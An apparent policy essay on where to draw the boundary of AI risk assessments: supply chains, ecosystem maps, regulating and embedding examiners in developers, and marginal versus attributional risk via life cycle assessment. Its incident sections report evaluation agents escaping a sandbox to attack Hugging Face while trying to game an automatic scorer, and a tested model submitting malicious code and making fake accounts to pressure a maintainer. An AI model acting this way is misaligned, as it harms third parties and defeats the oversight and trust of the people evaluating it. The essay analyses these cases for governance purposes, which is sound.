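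People whose data a developer takes may never use the product. Someone whose photograph Clearview AI used to build its facial recognition software could object to that even if the software never misidentified anyone. The EU's AI Act covers part of this stage of the supply chain by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. It has no comparable rule about pay for the workers who label training data.

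Further upstream, mines supply the metals for chips and servers. Under the widest boundary, the assessment includes the injuries and water pollution suffered by people who work in these mines or live nearby. It also includes the carbon emissions and water use of data centres, which are easier to measure.

A health service choosing between two equally accurate models might well want to know how their makers treated the people who labelled the data, and only an assessment of the whole supply chain would cover this. Someone could reasonably object that supply-chain harms are not particular to AI models, since a mine may supply phone makers too, and labour law could protect data labellers without any assessment of A's model. Some decisions also don't require such a wide assessment. A hospital deciding tonight whether to switch off a faulty chatbot does not need to know where the metals in its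 hardware came from.

### Mapping the chain

To trace a harm along the supply chain, an assessor first has to know who depends on whom. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a public map of these dependencies. The map records datasets, models and applications, and links them wherever one depends on another, as Microsoft's Bing depended on GPT-4. By 16 March 2023 it contained 356 links between 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations.

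If someone found dangerous medical errors in one of A's datasets, a map like this could show that A's model used the dataset, that B's chatbot used the model, and which other apps might have the same fault. A regulator could then warn all the developers involved. It could also see when a large part of a sector relied on one supplier.

But a link shows only that one thing depends on another, not whether two apps with the same model will fail on the same patients, which depends partly on how their makers adapted it. The absence of a link also doesn't show that two models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a map based on public information would have shown them as unrelated. The 70 applications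 can also have been only a small part of those in use, because many businesses never announce which model they have bought.

### Who would have to answer?

The main objection to the widest boundary is that it leaves nobody in particular answerable. In the example of the ten lenders, no lender behaves worse in the second world than in the first. Each has bought a model that meets the standard, and the model's developer can say that it never promised an error rate below 10%. The assessment would correctly show that 100,000 people could not get a loan, but a regulator would not know which company to hold responsible.

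The harm would also be hard to discover, since each lender sees only its own decisions. Toups and colleagues concede that individual decision-makers often cannot see that everyone else has failed the same person, and that none has an incentive to act alone because no single one of them is responsible. Official statistics may not help, because large American employers report the make-up of their workforce each year only in aggregate, so nobody can use the figures to follow one applicant from firm to firm. The researchers who studied pymetrics could follow applicants across firms only because the company agreed to share its data, and they worry that their findings may discourage others from sharing theirs.

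Dividing the chain into layers may not solve the problem. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) proposes three layers at which affected people could have a say. The foundation is the general-purpose model, and the surface consists of particular applications. Between them, each field has a "subfloor", which might include shared datasets, audits and ways to seek redress, controlled by a body such as a non-profit, a local government or a union. Taking part at the foundation is not enough by itself, so the scheme is meant to let people take part where they know the setting. But it also diffuses accountability. If the chatbot gave bad advice, A could say the health subfloor should have caught the fault, and the body in charge of the subfloor could blame B or C.

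Defenders of the wide boundary can reply that finding a harm and deciding who must fix it are separate tasks. A river authority may find that the water is poisonous even though every factory complies with its permit, and it can tighten the permits without proving that any factory broke the old ones. Similarly, a financial regulator could require each lender to offer rejected applicants a review that did not use the shared model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote several of the studies of monoculture, would have employers add some randomness to their screening, as Hedden and Raghavan explain. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could create their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets.

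The necessary data also exist more often than the objection implies. A vendor that serves many firms may, as pymetrics did, hold the records that would show whether those firms are rejecting the same people. Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to consider using their investigative powers to obtain such records, and legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms. Some checks need no private records. Leaderboards test hundreds of models on the same questions, so anyone with the models' answers can work out which models fail on the same ones.

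The objection is even weaker for some upstream harms. OpenAI had a contract with the firm that employed the Kenyan labellers, so it is fairly clear that OpenAI could have insisted on better pay. It is much less clear what A owes to people near a mine whose metal goes to hundreds of manufacturers, and an assessor would need a rule for dividing the responsibility.

For the symptom chatbot, a health regulator could start by sending the same vague message about chest pain to every health app it could find. If several apps gave the same false reassurance, the regulator would want to know whether they shared a model and which other apps it had missed. B could answer only for its own product, but A has the list of customers because it sells access to the model.

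## The case for assessing the company that develops the model

A's customer list is in the company's records, and testing its model would not reveal it. Tests also would not reveal who can copy the weights, what happens when an employee raises an alarm, or how A uses models that it never sells. People who want to assess the company think such facts often determine whether a dangerous ability leads to harm. They would still test models, but as one part of examining the organisation that trains, stores and runs them.

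### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for **entity-based regulation**, in which a law applies to a company because of features of the company itself. Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan is the Yale lawyer who would rely mainly on negligence law when someone has been hurt. Their sample law uses an illustrative threshold, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

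Proponents of assessing the company prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on training computation, partly because it is harder for new techniques to make a spending threshold obsolete. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual computation threshold. A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive people, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for the trait. Rules for particular uses would apply too late, since the trait would already be in the model and few customers could detect it.

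Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method from a company and use it to build its own model. A company might also have a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test even if the two would be dangerous together. Whether someone could combine them depends on the company's security and on who has access to each model.

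Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators can approve each drug. A bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because new attacks keep appearing and its developer has to keep responding.

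Supervising the company would also avoid having to decide how much change turns an old model into a new one, a problem that Sun and colleagues could not solve. A covered developer could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

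Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. A light version would require companies to publish their safety practices. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear power stations. They also accept mixed designs, like those California and New York now have, as a sensible intermediate step.

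### Looking beyond the system

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also argues for assessing companies in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*. The field has already widened its attention from models to systems, and he wants it to widen again. He says people should ask more often whether OpenAI or Anthropic will cause a catastrophe, a question he thinks cannot be reduced to whether each of their systems is safe.

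Security is his clearest example. How easily someone can steal a model depends partly on how quickly the company patches its software and whether employees can open work accounts on their own phones. The company also needs staff to detect misuse. If a customer asks thousands of questions about flaws in a piece of software, someone has to find out whether that customer maintains the software or plans to attack it.

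Brundage also describes a "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a company has a strong reason to deceive its assessors, the assessors cannot rely on testing the system they are given, because it may be the wrong one. They have to examine the company itself, for instance by interviewing engineers.

His argument about practicality is less convincing. He points out that companies revise their safety policies less often than their systems, so an assessor with limited time can examine a policy more thoroughly. But companies can change a policy when it matters most. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development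 if they approached certain danger points.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, some running on an unreleased model, and gave them tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Some of the agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

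The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

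Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. California's frontier AI law applied to OpenAI but, as KQED explains, did not require the company to report the incident. The law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), Bonta blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety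 and calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

### Which boundary would have caught it?

No customer was involved, and OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face a defective product, so an assessor studying ordinary deployments would have had nothing relevant to examine. A map of the whole ecosystem might have shown that many AI firms depend on Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI's agents were about to attack it.

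Testing the model is a more serious option, and METR had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved. According to its post dated 26 June (METR, 2026), it had access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version. But the experiment that went wrong also used a stronger internal model, and the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone. A test of one agent could have revealed a willingness to cheat, but not whether OpenAI would notice hundreds of agents cheating together.

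The attack happened during a model test. Testing without safeguards is probably the right way to measure a dangerous ability, and it is consistent with the European Commission's Code, but the risk then depends partly on the tester's network and supervision.

OpenAI's experiment seems to have been a deployment itself, with OpenAI as the user, so a safety engineer could have examined it as carefully as they would a hospital's chatbot, asking what would happen if the agents could reach one another or the internet. But an outside engineer would first have had to know that the experiment existed, which would have required access to the company.

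### When the tester is someone else

A second incident that month complicates the case for assessing developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

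Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute had chosen the test conditions. An assessor inside Anthropic might have found the model's tendency to attack without seeing the institute's set-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would also not cover the institute, which tests other organisations' models and does not spend $1 billion developing its own. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the behaviour itself was "a severe form of dishonesty".

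A company-level assessment needs to cover any organisation that runs powerful agents with safeguards off, including government testers. Assessors would ask each organisation much the same questions about isolation, monitoring and who can stop a test.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors used to mostly test models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models". A few months later, METR ran a pilot that looked further into the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

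The Hugging Face investigation went deeper still, but its terms were narrow. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have foreseen it or had fixed the problem.

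OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

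In October, Anthropic began a standing arrangement to give six METR staff access like that of employees (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under the publication terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

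OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the standards that apply to accountants would probably disqualify it. However, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic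 does not pay METR for the work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a fictional account of what compulsory examination of an AI developer might look like. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently inside an invented developer, Unicorn AI, which cannot refuse them. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a separate government team gets 30 days to test it. When that team finds greater hacking ability than Unicorn's own tests found, Unicorn has to halt internal use because its published rules require it.

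Even this scheme might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could run a hacking test on an unfinished model before the model counted as in internal use, so the 30-day check would come too late. The resident examiners would have had a better chance of preventing the attack, provided they looked at how Unicorn ran its tests as well as the results.

### Objections to the company boundary

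Besides the risk of box-ticking, Goemans and colleagues see two weaknesses in rules for companies. Such rules do little about open-weight models and development spread across many organisations, and strict entry requirements may protect established firms from competition.

Scattered development is a real problem. If A publishes its weights, examiners can judge whether A made that decision carefully, but they cannot supervise everyone who downloads them. In the case of the patient with the tight chest, examiners might discover that A knew its model missed heart attacks and never told B, but they would learn little about the roles of B and C.

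Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. If dangerous abilities spread to a manageable number of smaller firms, a second set of company rules might cover those firms. If the abilities spread more widely, governments might consider restricting who can have powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer beyond spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. But they think the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. Goemans and colleagues similarly regard company rules as a foundation for other measures.

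A large developer might also try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting itself up. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million would all fall below a $1 billion threshold. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such splits to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

How regulating developers affects competition depends on which firms the rules cover and what they require. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one, so a rule that applied to every developer would favour the largest firms. A high spending threshold would exempt the smaller firm. The concern about competition is stronger for licensing, because a newcomer that grew past the threshold would need permission to continue, and established firms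 might lobby to make permission hard to get.

Box-ticking is the most worrying of the three objections because company-level assessment relies heavily on documents and interviews. OpenAI took part in METR's pilot on internal agents, and the attack on Hugging Face came less than four months after the pilot's assessment period ended. One short exercise could hardly have been expected to prevent the attack, but the attack shows that a company can cooperate with assessors and still lose control of its agents.

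Examiners who stay at a company have a better chance of telling which precautions it actually takes and which exist only on paper. In ARI's story, the lead examiner notices that an evaluation which used to take six weeks now takes two, and asks why. Brundage also thinks assessors must sometimes examine individual systems to know whether a company follows its policies. At OpenAI, assessors could have asked staff to demonstrate detecting and stopping a thousand misbehaving agents, and timed them.

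## Should an assessment measure a share of harm or a change in harm?

Two assessors who both see OpenAI's staff pass such a test could still disagree about how much harm the company causes. One may be estimating the company's share of the existing harm, while the other is estimating how much harm would disappear if the company acted differently.

Suppose health chatbots give 1,000 pieces of seriously harmful advice a year, 400 of them through apps that use A's model. A's share of the harm is 400. If A withdrew its model, B and the other customers would probably keep their apps running on a rival's model. If that model made 380 such mistakes, A's withdrawal would reduce the harm by only 20. Someone dividing compensation between companies needs to know A's share, while a regulator deciding whether to order A's model off the market needs to know the change. In *AI safety is not a model property*,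 Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, which is a change in harm. People who seem to disagree about where to draw the boundary may be measuring different things, some a share of harm and others a change.

### Two kinds of life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment (LCA) researchers separated these questions in the 1990s, after long arguments about which data to use. An attributional LCA measures a product's share of the world's environmental burdens, and a consequential LCA measures how much the product changes those burdens. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, notes that a product can reduce them if it replaces something dirtier.

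An attributional study uses average data, which are a production system's total burden divided by its total output. A consequential study ideally uses marginal data, which describe the burden of producing a little more or a little less. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) gives an example with four producers that together make 45 units and emit 315 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, an average of 7 kg per unit. The three cleaner producers are at full capacity, so any extra unit has to come from the fourth, which emits 10 kg per unit. A customer who buys a unit from the cleanest producer, which emits 5 kg per unit, still causes 10 kg of new emissions, because someone else now has to buy from the fourth.

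The choice of question also moves the boundary, which can be wider or narrower in a consequential study than in an attributional one. Ekvall's example is a Swedish plant that produces heat and electricity. An attributional study of the heat divides the plant's emissions between the two products. If demand for heat determines how much the plant runs, a consequential study counts all the plant's extra emissions and subtracts those avoided at other power stations. If the heat is a by-product that the plant would produce anyway, the consequential study leaves the plant out and counts only what would otherwise have happened to the heat.

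A consequential assessment also excludes harm that has already happened. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment for society*, points out that an attributional study of a product in a shop includes its manufacture, while a consequential study of the decision to buy it does not, because the purchase cannot change the past. Suppose C is deciding whether to buy B's chatbot, and A's contractor mistreated data labellers two years ago. An attributional assessment of the chatbot would include that harm. A consequential assessment of C's purchase would leave it out, but would include any future labelling that A commissions because of sales like this one. It would also include the nurse's calls that the chatbot replaces, which are outside the chatbot's supply chain.

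### How corn ethanol went from a saving to an increase

The choice between these two measures can reverse a result. Producing and burning gasoline releases about 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy. A widely used life-cycle model estimated about 74 grams for ethanol made from American corn, or 20% less. The model counted about 135 grams from growing the corn, refining the fuel and burning it, then subtracted about 62 for the carbon dioxide the corn had absorbed from the air.

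Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that this credited ethanol with the benefit of using land but ignored what the land would otherwise have provided. They used a model of world agriculture to estimate what would happen if the United States produced an extra 56 billion litres of corn ethanol:

1. Ethanol producers would take the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol would replace about a third of the lost animal feed.
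2. Corn prices would rise by 40%, and American corn exports would be 62% lower than otherwise.
3. Farmers around the world would bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil.
4. Each converted hectare would release an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, clearing land added 104 grams per megajoule, bringing the total to 177 grams, 93% more than gasoline. Most of the emissions from clearing land come at the start, while replacing gasoline saves only about 18 grams per megajoule, so ethanol would take 167 years to offset them. Searchinger and colleagues also tried a more favourable scenario, with higher crop yields, half the emissions per hectare and cleaner ethanol production. Offsetting the emissions from clearing land still took 34 years.

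A Brazilian farmer who clears forest may never sell anything to an ethanol producer, so following the physical supply chain would not reveal this harm. But the model needed many assumptions about how farmers and consumers respond to prices. Wang and Haq (2008), in *Letter to Science*, replied within a week that researchers had been studying land-use change in biofuel assessments since the early 1990s. Later estimates were much lower. Thomas Hertel and colleagues put the effect at 27 grams per megajoule in 2010, and California's fuel regulator adopted a figure of about 20 grams in 2015. These estimates removed most of the large increase, but adding them to the original 74 grams would still eliminate ethanol's saving, making it slightly worse than gasoline or about the same.

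The 2008 study's model predicted that people would eat 0.9% less meat, and that about half the fall in meat and dairy consumption would reflect poorer diets in developing countries. This reduced emissions, so it counted as a benefit in the calculation, though Searchinger and colleagues noted that it was probably not a desirable one. Someone assessing an AI model could make a similar mistake by crediting a chatbot with reducing unnecessary hospital visits when some of the people who stayed away were seriously ill.

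### Do attributional results mislead policy makers?

The ethanol debate contributed to a wider dispute. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) argued in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits* that researchers often present attributional results as if policies based on them would deliver the apparent savings. If one fuel scores 20 grams lower than another, policy makers may expect to save 20 grams for every megajoule they switch. The attributional figures do not support that conclusion because they leave out how the rest of the economy would respond.

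Ekvall gives another example of how this can go wrong. Norway and Sweden generate little electricity from fossil fuels, so an attributional study there might conclude that efficient appliances hardly matter. But both countries trade electricity with their neighbours, so power saved in Sweden could allow a coal-fired station elsewhere to produce less.

Brander and colleagues report that some of Plevin's critics doubted that economic models could predict changes across a whole system, while others defended attributional results for product labels and for checking whether companies comply with regulations. Plevin and his co-authors complained in their *Response to Comments* (2014) that many of the criticisms concerned issues outside their article. They had not argued against every use of attributional LCA, and had accepted that it might help to allocate responsibility for environmental harm.

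They had a good answer to the point about uncertainty. If nobody knows whether a policy will reduce emissions, the policy maker needs to know that, and should prefer an option that helps under every plausible set of assumptions. A precise attributional figure does not remove the uncertainty, because it does not measure the policy's effect on emissions.

Still, the critics identified a real weakness in consequential studies. Ekvall points out that adding detail to an attributional study usually brings it closer to a final answer, whereas adding one more causal link to a consequential study can reverse the result. This also makes consequential studies easier to abuse, because a company that dislikes a regulation can nearly always find an uncertain side effect and call for more research. Finnveden and colleagues go further in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*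 (2022), disputing both that attributional studies are less relevant and that a clear boundary separates the two types. The attributional method is probably better for a label that thousands of firms must calculate the same way, but a government deciding whether to subsidise ethanol needs an estimate, even a rough one, of what the subsidy would change.

### What should a company take responsibility for?

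Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018), in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, argue that the choice depends partly on how a company views its social responsibility. A company might take responsibility for its value chain, its supply chain or the consequences of its actions, and each view requires a different model of the system. They argue that a responsible company must always consider the consequences of its own decisions, and may also take responsibility for other activities in its chain. They consider it inconsistent to take responsibility for what suppliers do while ignoring those consequences.

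Brander and colleagues think the attributional part is necessary too, partly because shares are meant to add up to the total harm, while estimates of separate changes generally don't. Another reason is that a company could take an almost unlimited number of actions at any moment, so "all the consequences of what we could do" is a poor starting point for deciding what to look after. They also argue that some responsibilities come with a role. Parents are responsible for their children even when they are not making a decision about them, and a producer may have a lasting duty towards people in its supply chain.

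They illustrate their solution with a food company whose fish come from trawlers that damage the seabed. The company first uses an attributional assessment to decide which harms it should manage, including the trawling. It then uses a consequential assessment to choose what to do. Switching to farmed fish would remove the trawling from its attributional assessment, but other companies would probably buy the wild fish and the damage would continue. Persuading the trawler company to change its equipment would reduce the damage.

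The two steps work well in the chatbot case. A might say that refusing to sell its model to B would have made no difference, because B would have bought a rival's model and the patient would have received the same bad advice. Few people would accept this as a reason for A to ignore her injury, even if it is true. Weidema and colleagues could reply that A had other options, such as fixing the fault, and that failing to take them also has consequences. An attributional assessment would help because A would list the injury as a problem before anyone had thought of a remedy. A could then compare remedies by how many injuries each would prevent.

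### Marginal risk as a consequential assessment

AI researchers rarely use the terms "attributional" and "consequential", but the idea of marginal risk is consequential:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of misuse from open-weight models. They applied them to sexual images that people alter or create without the subject's consent:

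1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures and people they know.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of a Telegram bot based on older technology had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Examine existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms.
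4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use that version without much skill. Real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Websites can still remove versions tailored to making such images.
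6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards on future models will not affect those already released, and people can share images through encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here, but they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for these searches, defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and the researchers knew of no successful criminal use of open models for this purpose. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

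An assessor could not simply reuse that result in 2026, because attackers have since used AI agents in real operations, including the state-sponsored group that built its attack around Claude Code. However, Claude is a closed model, and how much harm an open model adds depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. An open model adds less harm than its abilities suggest if attackers can reliably get the same help from a closed one, and more if the closed model's developer usually catches them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work.

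The fifth step most resembles the ethanol study, because the assessor has to predict how other people will respond. The evidence is also likely to be weakest at this step. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with their framework and found six of them incomplete. They also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

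### How developers compare themselves with rivals

Many developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities that would lead them to add protections or delay a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to choose a baseline in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Developers can use the level of risk at a fixed date, or ask how much their model adds to the risk.

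Google DeepMind's framework allows an assessment to measure the change in harm. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it suggests that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

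The EU's Code of Practice uses comparison more narrowly. It lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. A model that slightly increases risk therefore does not qualify, even if many similar models are already on the market.

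The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the heaviest testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, standardised testing for those at the same level, and lighter measures for those well below it. This would concentrate effort on the newest abilities, but the standard would change as closed models improved. An open model that could help someone make a pathogen might need the heaviest testing in 2026 and only light measures in 2028. Closed models also have safeguards that open ones lack, so an open model could add considerable risk even if it were far less capable.

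GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that if a company weakens its protections because a rival already has, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Those conditions probably do not hold for accidents such as bad health advice, which are likely to increase with the number of users. A phisher who already has one good model may gain little from a second, but a faulty chatbot could hurt each additional patient who relies on it. One company's decision could also lead many others to weaken their protections at once.

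### Ten small increases

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each is reported accurately. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after the tenth release the risk is 63% above its original level (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator that had set a limit of 20% above the original level would have stopped the fourth release, which would have taken the total increase to about 22%.

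Some of the increases would also be too small to measure if each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor. In the earlier uplift example, 30 out of 100 novices completed a laboratory task with A's model. If the success rate rose in step with the risk, the next model would raise it to 31.5%. Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. After ten releases, the rate would be about 49%, and researchers comparing the latest model with the original would have nearly the same chance of detecting the difference with only 100 people in each group.

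*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which might include only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their policies about which baseline they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the marginal approach with that of most mature safety-critical industries, which judge the risk remaining after safeguards against criteria set in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It particularly objects when developers justify a new open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, because they cannot withdraw either.

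The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that a company cannot call its contribution negligible if the total risk is unacceptable. With only three to ten developers at the frontier, the post argues, one company's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. This assumes that the companies contribute about equally and that their risks can be added together. If two firms are about to publish equally dangerous models, however, each can say that its own release adds no harm because the other will publish anyway. An assessor who considered both releases together would find that they cause all of the additional harm, and that the firms could prevent it by agreeing not to publish.

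A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Measured against 2023, the tenth developer appears to add 63%, though blocking its release would prevent only the last 5% increase. A regulator could ask for both figures and apply its limit to the total. It would then see that the tenth release adds little but would still take the total over the limit.

### What would settle the question?

The decision determines which estimate an assessor needs:

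| Decision | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Should A publish its model's weights? | The change in harm, compared with A selling access and keeping the weights |
| Should C replace its nurse line with the chatbot? | The change in harm, compared with keeping the nurse line |
| How should A and B divide the cost of compensating the patient? | Each company's share |
| Which harms should A monitor? | The harms linked to its model, then the change each remedy would bring |
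| Has the risk from AI-assisted attacks passed an agreed limit? | The total, measured against a fixed date |

The first two require a counterfactual, an estimate of what would happen otherwise, and a developer can easily choose a convenient one. "Someone else would release it" is too vague to check. A would have to say which model people would use instead, when it would be available and with what safeguards. It should then test both models on the same tasks, with equally skilled testers and the same tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

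A would also need evidence about behaviour, such as whether criminals move to another model within a day when a hosting company closes their accounts, or whether some give up. The time horizon also matters, because publishing the weights might add little risk this month but encourage three rivals to publish theirs next year. Ekvall points out that one household's lamp will almost certainly not cause anyone to build a power station, but there is a tiny chance that it will tip the decision, and its expected effect is proportional to the power it uses. By the same reasoning, a customer can't assume that one purchase has no expected effect on how A trains its next model.

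Nobody observes what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way, so Ekvall recommends presenting results as the consequences foreseeable within the chosen method. For AI, that would mean publishing a range of results and stating which assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

C could do better by running an experiment in which it offers the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its members, leaves the other half with the nurse line, and counts how many people in each group delay urgent care. In the earlier example, the rates were 2 and 1.5 delays per thousand bouts of illness. C would need about 110,000 bouts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Its members have only 10,000 bouts a year, so it would have to pool its results with other insurers. A cannot run a similar experiment on published weights because it cannot withhold them from a control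 group.

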